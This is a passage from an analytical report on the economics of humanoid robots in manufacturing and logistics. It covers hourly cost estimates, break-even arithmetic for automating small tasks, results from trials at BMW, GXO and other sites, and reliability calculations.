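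Larger production runs are the usual way to lower the cost. Agility aims to spend $75,000 on parts per robot once it builds 1,000 a year, and $30,000 once it builds 10,000 a year. With parts at $30,000 and other costs unchanged, a Digit would cost Agility $24,000 a year, or $6 an hour on two shifts. If it ran nonstop, it would cost $2.74 an hour. Agility has projected $2 to $3, so it must be counting on much cheaper servicing as well as cheaper parts, or on almost continuous work.

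Even if the $200,000 robot were free, deployment, software and maintenance would cost the customer $40,000 a year. On one shift, that is $20 an hour for a robot that works as fast as a person, compared with $30 for a worker. At half that speed, the robot would cost $40 for the same amount of work. Cheaper hardware can therefore make a fast robot worth buying for a single shift, but a slow one would also need lower service fees. Those fees might fall, since Agility plans to charge $36,000 a year for a service that costs it about $15,000, and competitors could undercut that price.

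Chinese list prices can therefore mislead. McKinsey cites Unitree humanoids at under $10,000 but notes that they have limited safety features and can carry almost nothing. UBTech's Walker S2, which does go to factories, costs more than a Digit. If a $30,000 robot could do Digit's job, and deployment and servicing cost what Agility charges, its work would cost $23 an hour on one shift. That is only 43% less than Digit's hourly cost, although the robot's price would be 85% lower.

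Trade rules may keep the cheapest machines from the customers with the most to gain. Edwards reports that the US Federal Communications Commission has moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on security grounds. Roland Berger says export controls force Western makers to pay two to three times as much for critical components. Where wages are low, robots are much harder to justify on cost. A machine that costs $80,000 a year costs $9.13 an hour even if it works non-stop at a person's speed, so it can't save money by replacing anyone who costs less than that.

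### When robots might cost less than workers

The consultancy Bain expects robots to do a wide range of physical tasks within five years at a cost that rivals or beats human labour. It also expects humanoids to be active 24 hours a day, the most favourable assumption possible about operating hours, which matter so much in Agility's example. William Blair, an investment bank, has published a model in which a humanoid's "wage" is below $10 an hour. RethinkX, a think tank that forecasts technological disruption, predicts the lowest figures, less than $1 an hour before 2035 and less than ten cents before 2045. To cost less than ten cents an hour, a robot that never stopped would need total costs below $876 a year, including electricity and repairs.

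Bain and Roland Berger sell advice to companies deciding whether to enter the market, and those clients need more advice if they think a large change is close. William Blair earns fees when companies raise money. RethinkX's reputation depends on disruption happening. These interests give the forecasters little reason to choose cautious assumptions, though they don't make the forecasts wrong.

The consultancies are more cautious in their details than in their headlines. Bain tells most companies it is too soon to spend significant capital on humanoids. Roland Berger says the cost of critical parts such as actuators, the motor units that move the joints, has to fall by 50–90%, and that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in volume use. It expects the parts for a pair of hands to cost about $1,400 by 2035, which would make yearly replacement affordable, but at today's prices replacement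 is a serious expense. In a summary of the study, Roland Berger says that humanoids have very few productive uses today, and that manufacturers often take on the simplest jobs to help develop the technology because the business case alone doesn't justify them.

Edwards is sceptical of humanoids, and he too has a commercial interest. He is chief technology officer of Plus One Robotics, which sells parcel-handling systems that compete with humanoids for warehouse budgets. He argues that a robot costing several hundred thousand dollars has to work around the clock to pay for itself, and that a site with that much work can buy a specialised machine instead. In the best demonstrations, he says, humanoids sort about 1,000 parcels an hour, while specialised robots handle 1,300 to nearly 3,000.

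His argument holds for a site with one big, steady job, because a job with enough hours to justify a humanoid also justifies a faster machine. It is weaker where no single job fills the day. Roland Berger suggests that a humanoid could load a machine during one shift and work in the logistics area during the next, which would keep it busy even if neither job were large. That works only if moving the robot is cheap, since every extra job can bring its own integration cost. Edwards doesn't dismiss humanoids altogether. He expects Tesla to reach commercially viable prices years before its competitors because of its experience of mass production.

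### The numbers nobody has published

Price forecasts can't settle this disagreement, because the models assume the robot's speed and reliability. Agility's comparison assumes that Digit does as much in an hour as a person, but Rojas notes that the company hasn't published how many totes (plastic warehouse bins) Digit moves in an hour. Agility instead agrees a target with each customer. Without a published rate, a buyer can't tell whether the right figure for two-shift work is $20 an hour or $40.

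Breakdowns can cost more than the robot's lost time. Suppose Digit stops once every two hours and someone who costs $30 an hour needs ten minutes to restart it. That adds $2.50 to each hour of robot work. If the stop also leaves ten people further down the line idle, at the same hourly cost, that adds another $25. A Digit on two shifts would then cost $47.50 an hour instead of $20, even if it kept pace with a person whenever it was running.

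## Why people still work in heavily automated factories

Even the most automated countries have many more factory workers than robots. South Korea has 1,066 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees, or one for about nine people, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026). Germany has one for about 21 people, and the world average is one for about 66. Makers of humanoid robots hope to sell them for the work people still do. Much of that work consists of tasks too small or too varied to justify a dedicated machine, so a robot that can do them may still not be worth buying.

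### The jobs that are left

In car factories, robots mostly do jobs in which identical parts arrive in the same place every time, such as welding body panels. People do much of the other work. They fit seats, trim and cables during final assembly, and inspect the results. They also pick the right parts for each car and sort them into kits, load parts into machines, move goods between automated stations and restart machines that have stopped.

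Wiring is a good example of why these jobs are hard to automate. A car's wire harness is a bundle of soft cables that bend differently each time someone picks them up. Policy Gradients' *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped*, an essay in favour of industrial robots, calls harness assembly one of the last almost entirely manual processes in carmaking. In Gasgoo's *"Cyber Workers" Building Cars* (2026), Lu Peng, who directs final-assembly technology at the Chinese carmaker FAW, says conventional robots handle the variety of final assembly badly because they depend on preset programs and fixed paths.

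Other jobs look simple but need a person there. The first task for humanoids at Volvo's Ghent plant is to place components into two fixtures, according to Potter's *Volvo Says Humanoid Robots Will Work Alongside Line Workers*. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026) reports that Mercedes is testing humanoids for sorting and handling components, and that Hyundai intends to have them organise parts for human assembly workers.

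Automating one task usually leaves people to do the tasks around it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a production stage in a motor factory where one operator ran a machine for dipping circuit boards, soldered cables by hand, and checked the finished motors.

| Operator's work | Seconds per cycle | Share of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Running the dipping machine | 72.6 | 23% |
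| Soldering cables | 162.8 | 51% |
| Checking finished motors | 83.6 | 26% |

A robot took over the soldering, but the operator still loads and unloads material, restarts machines after faults and inspects the motors. If dipping and checking still take 156 of the original 319 seconds, one operator could handle at most about twice as many motors. Loading the robot and clearing its faults also take time, so the real gain is smaller. If the factory doesn't need more motors, it saves money only by finding the operator something else to do for half the day.

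### When a dedicated machine pays

A machine built for one job pays for itself only if the labour it saves each year is worth more than the machine costs each year. If the job takes h hours of labour a year, a worker costs w an hour, and the machine costs I to install, lasts L years and needs m a year in upkeep, the condition is

h × w > I ÷ L + m

Suppose integration costs $250,000, the installation lasts five years and a worker costs $30 an hour. Ignoring upkeep and the price of the robot itself, the job has to take at least

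$250,000 ÷ 5 ÷ $30 ≈ 1,670 hours a year

Adding a robot at the average North American price of about $61,000 raises the threshold to about 2,070 hours, slightly more than one person works in a year. A job that keeps one person busy on each of two shifts easily exceeds it.

A job that takes 400 hours a year, or a little over an hour and a half each working day, doesn't justify a $250,000 robot installation. Automating it saves $12,000 a year, or $60,000 over five years. A cheaper robot would not help much, since most of the cost is setup. Policy Gradients attributes the setup cost largely to the need to bring every part to the robot in the same position and orientation.

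Frequent product changes make the condition harder to meet. If the factory has to rebuild the installation after two years instead of five, the job must involve 4,170 hours of work a year to meet it, more than two full-time workers provide. Cang Yu, a vice president at the humanoid maker Galbot, told Gasgoo that even battery packs with the same specification can have labels in different places for different carmakers, and that the next model often arrives before a modified line has paid for itself. Galbot profits if manufacturers believe this, but the arithmetic supports his claim for any line whose products change every year or two.

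### Combining several small jobs

If a general-purpose robot does several small jobs, none of them has to pay for the whole robot, but each one still has to pay for its own setup. If the robot costs R a year before any setup, and each of n similar jobs costs S to set up, the robot pays when

n × h × w > R + n × S ÷ L

At Agility's planned prices for the Digit 5, R is $76,000 a year without the deployment fee. If every job takes a person 400 hours a year at $30 an hour:

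| Setup cost per job | Jobs needed to break even | Robot hours a year at a person's speed | Robot hours a year at half that speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| $10,000 | 8 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| $20,000 | 10 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| $40,000 | 19 | 7,600 | 15,200 |
| $60,000 | Never breaks even | – | – |

If setup costs $40,000 per job, even a robot as fast as a person could not work enough hours to justify the cost, since the 20 hours a day promised for Digit come to 7,300 a year. For a robot half as fast, a setup cost of $20,000 is already too high. Agility plans to charge that much to deploy one robot, although a second job at the same site might cost less to set up.

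These figures assume that each setup lasts five years. If the product changes every year, even a $10,000 setup leaves only $2,000 of each job's $12,000 saving, and the robot would need 38 jobs. A humanoid would therefore make niche tasks worth automating in such a factory only if staff could teach it each new job for a few thousand dollars at most. Volvo's staff in Ghent are trying something similar with robots that learn by imitating a demonstration. But they are still teaching the first task, and Volvo does not plan a wider pilot until the first half of 2027.

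The timing and location of a robot's jobs also matter. A robot cannot load two machines at the same time, and it does no useful work while it walks across the plant. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem with AI software. AI was more likely to carry out a step in a job if it also did the step next to it, and it did less of a job when the steps suited to it were scattered. The study is not about robots, but scattered steps should be an even bigger obstacle for a machine that has to move between them.

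Saving 400 hours may also be worth less than $12,000 to a factory. If the time comes in ten-minute pieces from several people's days, the factory needs as many workers as before unless managers can reorganise the remaining work.

### The same rule in computer vision

The best measurement of the fixed-cost rule comes from a study of software that interprets images. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) asked how many visual tasks American businesses could save money by automating. They identified 420 visual tasks in a government database of occupations, asked people who knew the work how accurate a system would have to be at each one, and estimated what such a system would cost over five years. They then compared that cost with the pay of the people doing the task in firms of different sizes.

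In one example, a bakery employs five bakers who earn $48,000 each. Checking ingredients is about 6% of their work, so automating it could save about $14,000 a year. The engineering for a vision system costs $1,765,000 at the start and $242,840 a year to maintain, or almost $600,000 a year over five years. A bakery would need about 200 bakers to save that much, and data and computing would add to the cost.

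Svanberg and colleagues found that only 23% of the pay for visual tasks was for work that would cost firms less to automate than to have people do. A company with 5,000 employees, which is larger than 99.9% of American firms, could profitably automate less than a tenth of its visual work. If a single system did each task for the whole economy, the share would rise to 88%.

The 23% is imprecise because they took their engineering costs from one six-month project and applied them to every task. The share rose to 49% when they assumed that the data and computing were free and that a small team could do the engineering for $165,000 plus $122,840 a year. Even then, half of the work was too scattered among firms to be worth automating.

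Vision systems have become easier to build since 2024, but the effect on these estimates depends on which costs fell. Computing was already a minor expense in the study, at about $800 for a processor running throughout a working year, so cheaper engineering matters much more. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) note in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that firms increasingly start from a ready-made model, which is sometimes good enough without further training. For those firms, the 49% estimate is probably more accurate than the original 23%.

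Li and colleagues give a lower figure than the earlier study. They estimate that automation would be worthwhile for work that accounts for 10.8% of the pay for visual tasks if each firm built its own systems, and 99.6% if one system served the whole economy. The lower figure doesn't show that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026, because the newer model takes several of its costs from the earlier study and lets firms automate part of a task. In both studies, automation is much more worthwhile when many users share a system.

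Robot makers can spread only some costs across customers this way. If one company teaches its robots to sort bolts, it can copy the skill to every customer's robots at almost no cost. But each factory still has to buy the machines, make them safe and fit them into its own line. A shared robot "brain" could therefore make many more small jobs worth automating, though probably not nearly all of them, despite what the vision estimates might suggest.

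### How much is left to save

How much a factory can save with robots also depends on labour's share of its total cost. If the remaining workers account for 10% of total cost and robots halve that, after counting what the robots themselves cost, total cost falls by 5%. Even if the robots were free and replaced every worker, it would fall by only 10%.

| Labour's share of total cost | Saving if robots halve labour cost | Saving if labour cost nothing |
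| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 10% | 5% | 10% |
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 30% | 15% | 30% |

These shares are illustrative, but halving the labour at one stage is realistic, since soldering took 51% of the operator's time in the motor factory. Vision software provides a measured limit for the economy as a whole. Svanberg and colleagues estimate that visual tasks make up about 1.6% of what American businesses spend on pay, and that those worth automating firm by firm make up 0.4%. Li and colleagues put the worthwhile share at less than 4% of all American pay, even if one system served the whole country. Robots that can also handle objects could do much more, but their savings are limited for the same reason.

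Robots could save a carmaker more than 5% of its costs, because the prices of the parts it buys include its suppliers' wages. Suppose the carmaker's own workers account for 10% of its costs and bought parts for 60%, and that a fifth of the parts bill is suppliers' labour. If robots halve labour costs everywhere and the suppliers pass on their savings, the carmaker saves 11% of its costs instead of 5%.

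A small saving can also be large compared with profit. A company that spends $95 to earn $100 makes $5. If its costs fall by 5%, it makes $9.75, almost twice as much. But it keeps the extra profit only until its competitors buy the same robots and cut their prices. Most of the benefit then goes to car buyers. The robot makers cannot charge more than their customers save.

### When the last worker is the bottleneck

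A worker's wage can be a poor guide to what the work is worth. In many kinds of work, one badly done task can spoil everything else. The economist Michael Kremer set out this idea in 1993 in what became known as the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook who follows most but not all of the steps in a recipe.

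In the model, a product's quality equals the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. With ten tasks, each done right 99% of the time, about 90% of products come out right. If one of those tasks is done right only 90% of the time, the figure drops to 82%. Improving that task to 99% raises good output by a tenth, although the task may be a tiny part of the wage bill.

The best argument against judging robots by the wages they save is that a faster robot can also raise the output of a whole line. Suppose a line earns $10,000 an hour after paying for materials, and a worker at the slowest station costs $30 an hour. A robot that did this job 10% faster would earn the factory up to $1,000 more an hour, until another station became the slowest.

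Conversely, a robot that is 10% slower at the same station loses $1,000 an hour to save $30. In August 2026, BMW's head of logistics said the humanoids on trial at its South Carolina plant were still slower than people, Carscoops reports. Small differences in reliability matter too. Xiaomi says its humanoids succeed 98% of the time at a nut-fitting station, which Gasgoo describes as one percentage point behind people. If people manage 99%, the robots fail twice as often, and someone has to find and fix each mistake.

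The price a factory will pay for a robot at a bottleneck depends on the cost of hiring a person instead, not only on the bottleneck's value. If a person can do the job equally well for $30 an hour, the factory has no reason to pay $300 an hour for a robot, however much the line earns. The O-ring argument therefore justifies a much higher price only where the robot does the job better than a person, or where the factory cannot hire anyone to do it.

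*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) extends the theory to workers who divide their time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can concentrate on the others and do them better. This can make the worker more valuable and raise wages. The benefit of automating one task therefore depends on which others the factory has already automated. Even if machines improve steadily, a company may automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once. If this is right, slow sales of humanoids to factories today are weaker evidence against future demand than they appear.

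### Tesla's attempt to automate final assembly

A bad bottleneck proved expensive for Tesla when it began to mass-produce its Model 3. Tesla had assumed that a highly automated factory, with robots doing final assembly, would lower its costs, according to Gardner Web's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*. In 2017, Elon Musk boasted that the robots were giving Tesla a competitive advantage over older carmakers, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*.

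Tesla missed its target of 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter of 2018, with a goal of 5,000 only three months away, NZ Herald reported. The company removed what CEO Elon Musk called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts" that had not worked. In April 2018, Musk admitted that too many robots had contributed to months of "production hell", and Tesla began to rely more on people, according to *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018).

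The delay cost far more than the robots could have saved in wages. At $35,000 a car, missing the goal by 2,500 cars a week postponed $87.5 million of sales each week. A thousand extra workers at $30 an hour would have cost $1.2 million a week. The risk was not new, since General Motors had serious trouble with factory robots in the 1980s.

Musk's admission is credible because it embarrassed him, but robots were not the only cause. He also said that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once, according to GeekWire. *Tesla's problem*, from the business school IMD, concludes that Tesla overlooked how well people adapt to change when it pursued full automation.

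Humanoid makers are trying to build machines that can adapt, as people do. Tesla's conveyors and fixed robots needed parts to arrive predictably, which a good humanoid would not. Tesla's experience is therefore strong evidence against using rigid machines for varied work, but weak evidence about flexible ones. A carmaker would still lose as much money when a humanoid stopped the line as when a conveyor did.

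### What else could do the small jobs

Humanoid robots have to beat other alternatives as well as human workers. Factories can use arms on wheels, collaborative robots (arms designed to work safely near people), or conventional robots with better software. They can also redesign the product or the line to eliminate the difficult job, or keep paying someone to do it.

Many factory floors are flat, so it is hard to justify giving robots legs. Sterling Anderson, the product chief at General Motors, has said that hands are useful in a factory but "it's not clear that legs are", Carscoops reports. GM is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. In an interview with Farrar (2026), Andy Wu of Harvard Business School argues that specialised robots are cheaper and more effective than humanoids for nearly every use, and that wheels or four legs are almost always better than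 two. Wheeled robots cannot climb stairs, but a factory can usually keep its small jobs on one floor.

Collaborative robots have been available for years, and they need less safety fencing than ordinary industrial arms. Lu told Gasgoo that they have to slow down near people, which makes them less productive. They also usually stay in one place, so a factory needs either several of them or someone to move them. Still, Huang (2026) writes in *AI and robots force an auto industry reckoning* that most manufacturers prefer collaborative machines and tools built for particular tasks to humanoids.

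Redesigning the product can be the cheapest option. If two carmakers agree to put the label in the same place on their battery packs, an ordinary machine can handle both. Clothing makers have tried stiffening fabric with chemicals so that robots can handle it like sheet metal. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told The New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" when simpler equipment would do the same repetitive job. His criticism does not apply to tasks that have no simple solution, such as most wiring.

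For a job that takes 400 hours a year, hiring a worker is still usually better than buying a robot. It costs $12,000 a year, the worker can learn the job quickly, and the factory can stop paying when the product changes. A robot has an advantage mainly when the work is dangerous, the hours are unpopular or nobody applies.

### Whether humanoids are only a stage

Policy Gradients accepts that humanoid robots may be useful in the near term but calls them "transition labor". It compares existing plants that replace people with humanoids to the first factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors but kept the old layout. Those factories gained little until engineers rearranged the machines around the flow of work. Similarly, a new factory designed for machines might not need robots with heads and legs.

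Another essay, *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing*, suggests that the software humanoids need would also benefit competing machines, so humanoids would lose much of their advantage just as they became capable. If AI becomes good enough for a humanoid to do any factory job a person can, engineers should also be able to use it to build specialised machines quickly, or to do the same work with simpler hardware. Conventional arms could then adjust to parts in slightly different positions, which would cut the setup costs that now make niche tasks uneconomic to automate.

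This is plausible, but software does not remove the need to design, build and install a special machine. A mass-produced humanoid would be available immediately and could move to another job later. According to Automation World's *Should Manufacturers Care About Humanoid Robots?*, the best opportunity is in highly automated existing plants, where current robots cannot automate any more of the work and a new building would cost too much. Such plants can operate for decades, so a transition could last long enough to support a large industry.

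Farrar's interview with Wu also contains the best argument for humanoids over specialised machines. A smartphone is far more complicated than a barcode scanner but costs much less, because factories make over a billion phones a year. Humanoids could become cheaper than simpler robots if companies made millions of them a year, which Wu thinks would require many households to buy them. The industry makes only about 55,000 a year, and a robot built to fold laundry at home would also have to be tough enough for factory work.

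For investors, the length of the transition matters as much as its size. Those who pay share prices like Unitree's are counting on a decade of fast growth followed by large profits, so those prices would be too high even if factories bought humanoids for ten years and then switched to other machines.

### Are factories really short of workers?

Supporters of humanoid robots often say that factories cannot find enough people. The International Federation of Robotics refers to "persistent labor shortages" in most developed economies. Bain's *Humanoid robots at work* warns that the world could be short of nearly 8 million manufacturing workers by 2030. The size of the shortage matters because a robot is worth much more to a factory that cannot hire, as the O-ring argument shows.

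Bain's projected shortage of 8 million workers would be about 2.4% of the world's manufacturing workforce. That workforce is roughly 330 million people, calculated from the 5 million industrial robots in use and the ratio of 152 robots for every 10,000 employees. The shortage is a projection, not a count of current vacancies.

Wages and vacancies are a better test of whether workers are scarce. If they were, pay for factory jobs should rise faster than pay for similar work elsewhere, and vacancies should stay open longer even after employers improve their offers. Vacancies alone are weak evidence, because a factory with high staff turnover is always advertising jobs. Wan Xin, head of strategy at UQI, a logistics-robot company that UBTech co-founded, told Gasgoo that Chinese car plants struggle to recruit for assembly, picking and inspection, and that labour costs keep rising. Rising pay is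 consistent with a shortage, but pay also rises in a growing economy with plenty of workers.

Low pay may explain some of the difficulty in hiring. The median American wage for moving goods by hand is $18.38 an hour, and employers who say nobody wants the job might find workers if they paid more.

Raising the wage can be expensive, though. Suppose a factory has 100 workers who each cost $30 an hour, and it needs five more but can attract them only by paying $33. If it has to give everyone the same raise, the five new workers cost $165 an hour and the raises for the others cost $300, so each extra hour of work costs $93. A Digit robot that worked as fast as a person would cost $40 an hour on a single shift, so buying five would be cheaper. The factory's wages would then stay flat even though it could not hire the workers it needed at $30, so flat wages do not disprove a shortage.

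Some companies are trying to use robots to employ fewer people, as well as to fill vacancies. Carscoops has reported that GM grades its suppliers on how many workers they replace with robots. It has also reported that Hyundai's workers went on strike over the company's robots, which suggests that they wanted to keep their jobs.

Wan's forecast depends on replacing current workers too. China's car industry employs more than 5 million people, and Wan calculates that replacing 15% of them within three to five years would take at least 750,000 humanoids. That is about as many as IDC expects the whole world to buy in 2030 for all uses. The calculation assumes one robot for each worker. If JPMorgan is right that it takes two humanoids to match one person, the number doubles, but it halves again if each robot works two shifts. The 15% is also an assumption, and whether carmakers get near it will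 depend on how much it costs to teach the robots each new job.

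## What trials in factories and warehouses have found

Companies have been testing humanoid robots at working sites since 2023. The two best-known trials were at a BMW car plant in South Carolina and at the logistics company GXO's warehouse in Georgia. In both places the robots did real work for months, but nobody has published how their hourly output compared with a person's. For comparison, the table includes Vulcan, a robot arm that Amazon uses.

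| Site and robot | Job | Robots and time | Speed against a person | Error rate | What the customer did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BMW, South Carolina (Figure 02) | Loading metal parts for welding | 2, about 11 months | Not published | Target below 1%, result not published | Started a newer model on another job |
| GXO, Georgia (Digit) | Moving plastic bins to a conveyor | 3, under contract since June 2024 | Not published | About 2% | Ordered for two more sites |
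| Schaeffler, South Carolina (Digit) | Factory handling work | 3 or 8, since early 2025 | Not published | Not published | Kept the robots working |
| Toyota, Canada (Digit) | Factory handling work | 7 contracted, 3 being installed in April 2026 | Not published | Not published | Signed a rental contract after a pilot |
| Amazon (Vulcan arm) | Picking and storing goods | In regular use | Close to human | Probably below 1% | Moved it into regular use |

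Robot makers and their customers supplied nearly all of these results, and no one has published how often a person had to step in during any of the humanoid trials.

### Two robots at BMW

Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that Figure kept two of its Figure 02 humanoids at BMW's Spartanburg plant for 11 months. A robot took three sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture, within 5 millimetres of the right position, for ordinary robot arms to weld. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robots worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and loaded more than 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours.

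Figure aimed for each cycle to take no more than 84 seconds, for all three parts to be in place in more than 99% of cycles, and for nobody to have to pause or reset the robot during a shift. It has published these targets but not how often the robots met them.

At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts took 30,000 cycles, so the robots averaged roughly 150 seconds per cycle over 1,250 hours. Robots working nonstop at the target speed would have completed about 53,600 cycles in that time, so these did 56% of the work that the target speed would have allowed. They may have been fast enough but spent hours waiting for the line or running tests. The 1,250 hours also equal only 125 ten-hour shifts, or about six months of weekdays for a single robot, so the two robots probably took turns.

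*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that BMW had to add safety barriers and partitions and improve the plant's 5G coverage, even though humanoids are supposed to fit into existing workplaces. The robot's forearm broke more often than any other part, and Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model.

Figure then retired the robots. BMW announced in June 2026 that the newer Figure 03 would start on a different job at Spartanburg, taking unsorted components out of large containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs. Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production* gives neither the number of robots nor a price. eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026) reports that BMW is also testing humanoids in Leipzig. The company clearly thinks the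 technology is worth more of its time, but a second trial on a new job is weaker evidence of its value than an order for twenty robots to do the first job would have been.

### Digit's 100,000 totes

Agility's Digit has the longest commercial record of any Western humanoid. At GXO's site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, it lifts plastic totes off small mobile robots and puts them on conveyors. GXO began with a pilot in late 2023 and signed a rental contract in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). By November 2025 Digit had moved 100,000 totes.

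钛媒体 calculates that this comes to only about 196 totes a day, roughly what one warehouse worker might move in a shift. Counting only weekdays, it is about 270. Agility's slides from October 2026 list three robots at GXO, so each may have moved fewer than 100 totes a day. These figures measure how much work the robots did, not how fast they can go, since they can't move totes that haven't arrived. However, a customer who pays by the month also pays for the time the robots spend waiting.

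Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports about 98% accuracy "while on-task" at GXO. If that means 2% of totes went wrong, someone had to sort out about five of the 270 totes handled each day. That is tolerable, but the same error rate would be much less so at 2,000 totes a day.

GXO has ordered more Digit robots, which will start work at warehouses in North Carolina and Tennessee in early 2027. The sites will use the current Digit 4 before moving to Digit 5, according to EconoTimes' *GXO Plans Humanoid Robot Rollout at Two More U.S. Sites in 2027* (2026). Yet GXO's chief executive, Patrick Kelleher, told investors in August 2026 that the company had run 45 humanoid pilots without earning a return on any humanoid, and that a return was still some years away. 钛媒体 concludes that GXO is paying to gain experience early.

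In November 2026 GXO also signed a letter of intent with Apptronik for up to 1,000 Apollo humanoids over four years, provided they meet agreed productivity and safety targets. Apollo has reached 96% of human productivity in tests such as putting together kits of items, according to 商傳媒's *物流巨頭GXO擴大自動化 擬引進千台人形機器人* (2026). That is the best speed figure for any humanoid in an American warehouse job, but the two companies ran their evaluations at Apptronik's own test site, as Nexithon Technologies notes. The site doesn't have the late lorries, crushed boxes and night shifts of a working warehouse.

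Schaeffler, a German maker of car and machine parts, has had Digit working eight-hour shifts in Cheraw, South Carolina, since early 2025. It also owns part of Agility, according to New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* (2026), so its decision to keep the robots is weaker evidence than GXO's. Toyota's Canadian manufacturing arm signed a contract for seven robots after testing them, which is stronger evidence than Schaeffler's decision.

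Digit robots have logged more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to The Robot Report. At about 2,000 hours a year for a full-time employee, that is about 32 worker-years, or 16 if Digit works at half a person's speed. 钛媒体 estimates 720 to 2,400 hours per robot per year, assuming each site had three to five robots for one to two years. Even if a Digit 5 were as fast as a person, it would have to work 2,700 hours a year to break even against a $30-an-hour worker, which is above the top of that range.

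### Chinese factories and Hyundai

Chinese companies have published more figures for speed and errors, but most lack enough detail to check. UBTech's chief brand officer, Michael Tam, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the Walker S2 was 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at some jobs, such as stacking boxes. UBTech has no reason to understate its robot's productivity, so this figure is more believable than most. It also fits JPMorgan's estimate that two humanoids do the work of one person.

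Other makers report better results on single, narrow jobs:

- The battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability, according to Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI. The connectors hang on flexible cables, which robots usually handle badly.
- PIABOT's G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in an eight-hour trial without an error, and cut the cycle for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9, Nexithon Technologies reports. If 18 seconds was a worker's time, the robot raised output by 40%. If it was the robot's own earlier time, the comparison reveals nothing about people.
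- Aitu's sewing robots separate pieces of fabric successfully 97% of the time, and the expected payback period is 18 months.

Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid, and owns the factories where Atlas would work. In January 2026 it said that Atlas would start sorting parts into sequence at its plant near Savannah, Georgia, in 2028, and would move on to assembling components by 2030. Few customers can know a robot better than Hyundai knows Atlas, so its two-year wait is a reason to doubt the faster schedules of start-ups. Hyundai's eventual use of Atlas, like Tesla's use of Optimus, will be weaker evidence of demand than sales to outside customers.

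### Robots without legs

Machines with learned control already do useful warehouse work, but the successful ones aren't humanoid. Amazon's Vulcan is a fixed arm that picks goods from storage shelves and puts them into compartments. It must handle books, bottles and bags of sweets without crushing them. Rivière and Denain estimate that it is about as fast as a person on each movement, and it calls for help in the rare cases it can't manage. Boston Dynamics' Stretch, a wheeled machine with one arm, appears to unload heavy boxes faster than people do. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse systems are over 99% reliable, and perhaps 99.9%.

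Both machines avoid much of what makes humanoids difficult. Vulcan works in an area with no people and hardly moves, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right place. In February 2026, the same survey found a humanoid doing a comparable job only in a demonstration, where Figure's robot sorted parcels for an hour with about 95% accuracy, at roughly a quarter of the speed of an average worker. Vulcan and Stretch are good evidence that better robot software can raise productivity, but they are relevant to the price of a humanoid maker's shares only because they show what its product will have to beat.

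### Why 99% can be too low

At BMW's 84-second cycle, a robot runs about 343 cycles in an eight-hour shift. If it succeeds in 99% of them, it fails three or four times per shift on average. If failures are independent and the success rate per cycle is p, the chance of a shift with no failures is p³⁴³.

| Success per cycle | Failures per eight-hour shift | Average time between failures | Shifts with no failure |
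| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 17 | 28 minutes | Almost none |
| 98% | 7 | 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.1% |
| 99% | 3.4 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 3% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 23 hours | 71% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 233 hours | 97% |

Figure's two reliability targets at BMW were very different. A robot that barely met the 99% target for placing parts would still misplace parts about four times in a ten-hour shift. To meet the target of no interventions, it would have to notice and correct nearly all of those mistakes itself.

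Failures add up quickly along a line. With twenty such robots in a row, each 99% reliable, one would fail about every seven minutes. If every failure stopped the line and took ten minutes to fix, the line would be stopped for longer than it ran. Factories keep extra parts between stations so that a short stop at one doesn't halt the others, but storing them takes up space and costs money.

People make mistakes too, but they usually notice and fix them within seconds. The consequences of a failure matter as much as the failure rate. When a sewing robot picks up two pieces of cloth instead of one, it can put them down and try again, so a 97% success rate may be good enough. Welding a badly seated panel into a car is a much more expensive mistake.

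Short trials can't show whether a robot is reliable enough. PIABOT's 2,283 tasks without an error are impressive, but a robot with a true error rate of 0.13% would have a 5% chance of the same result, even though it would average about three errors in a shift of that length. To show with similar confidence that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a maker needs about 30,000 consecutive attempts without a failure. BMW's trial had about that many cycles, but unfortunately Figure did not publish the failures.

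### Thirty unfamiliar homes

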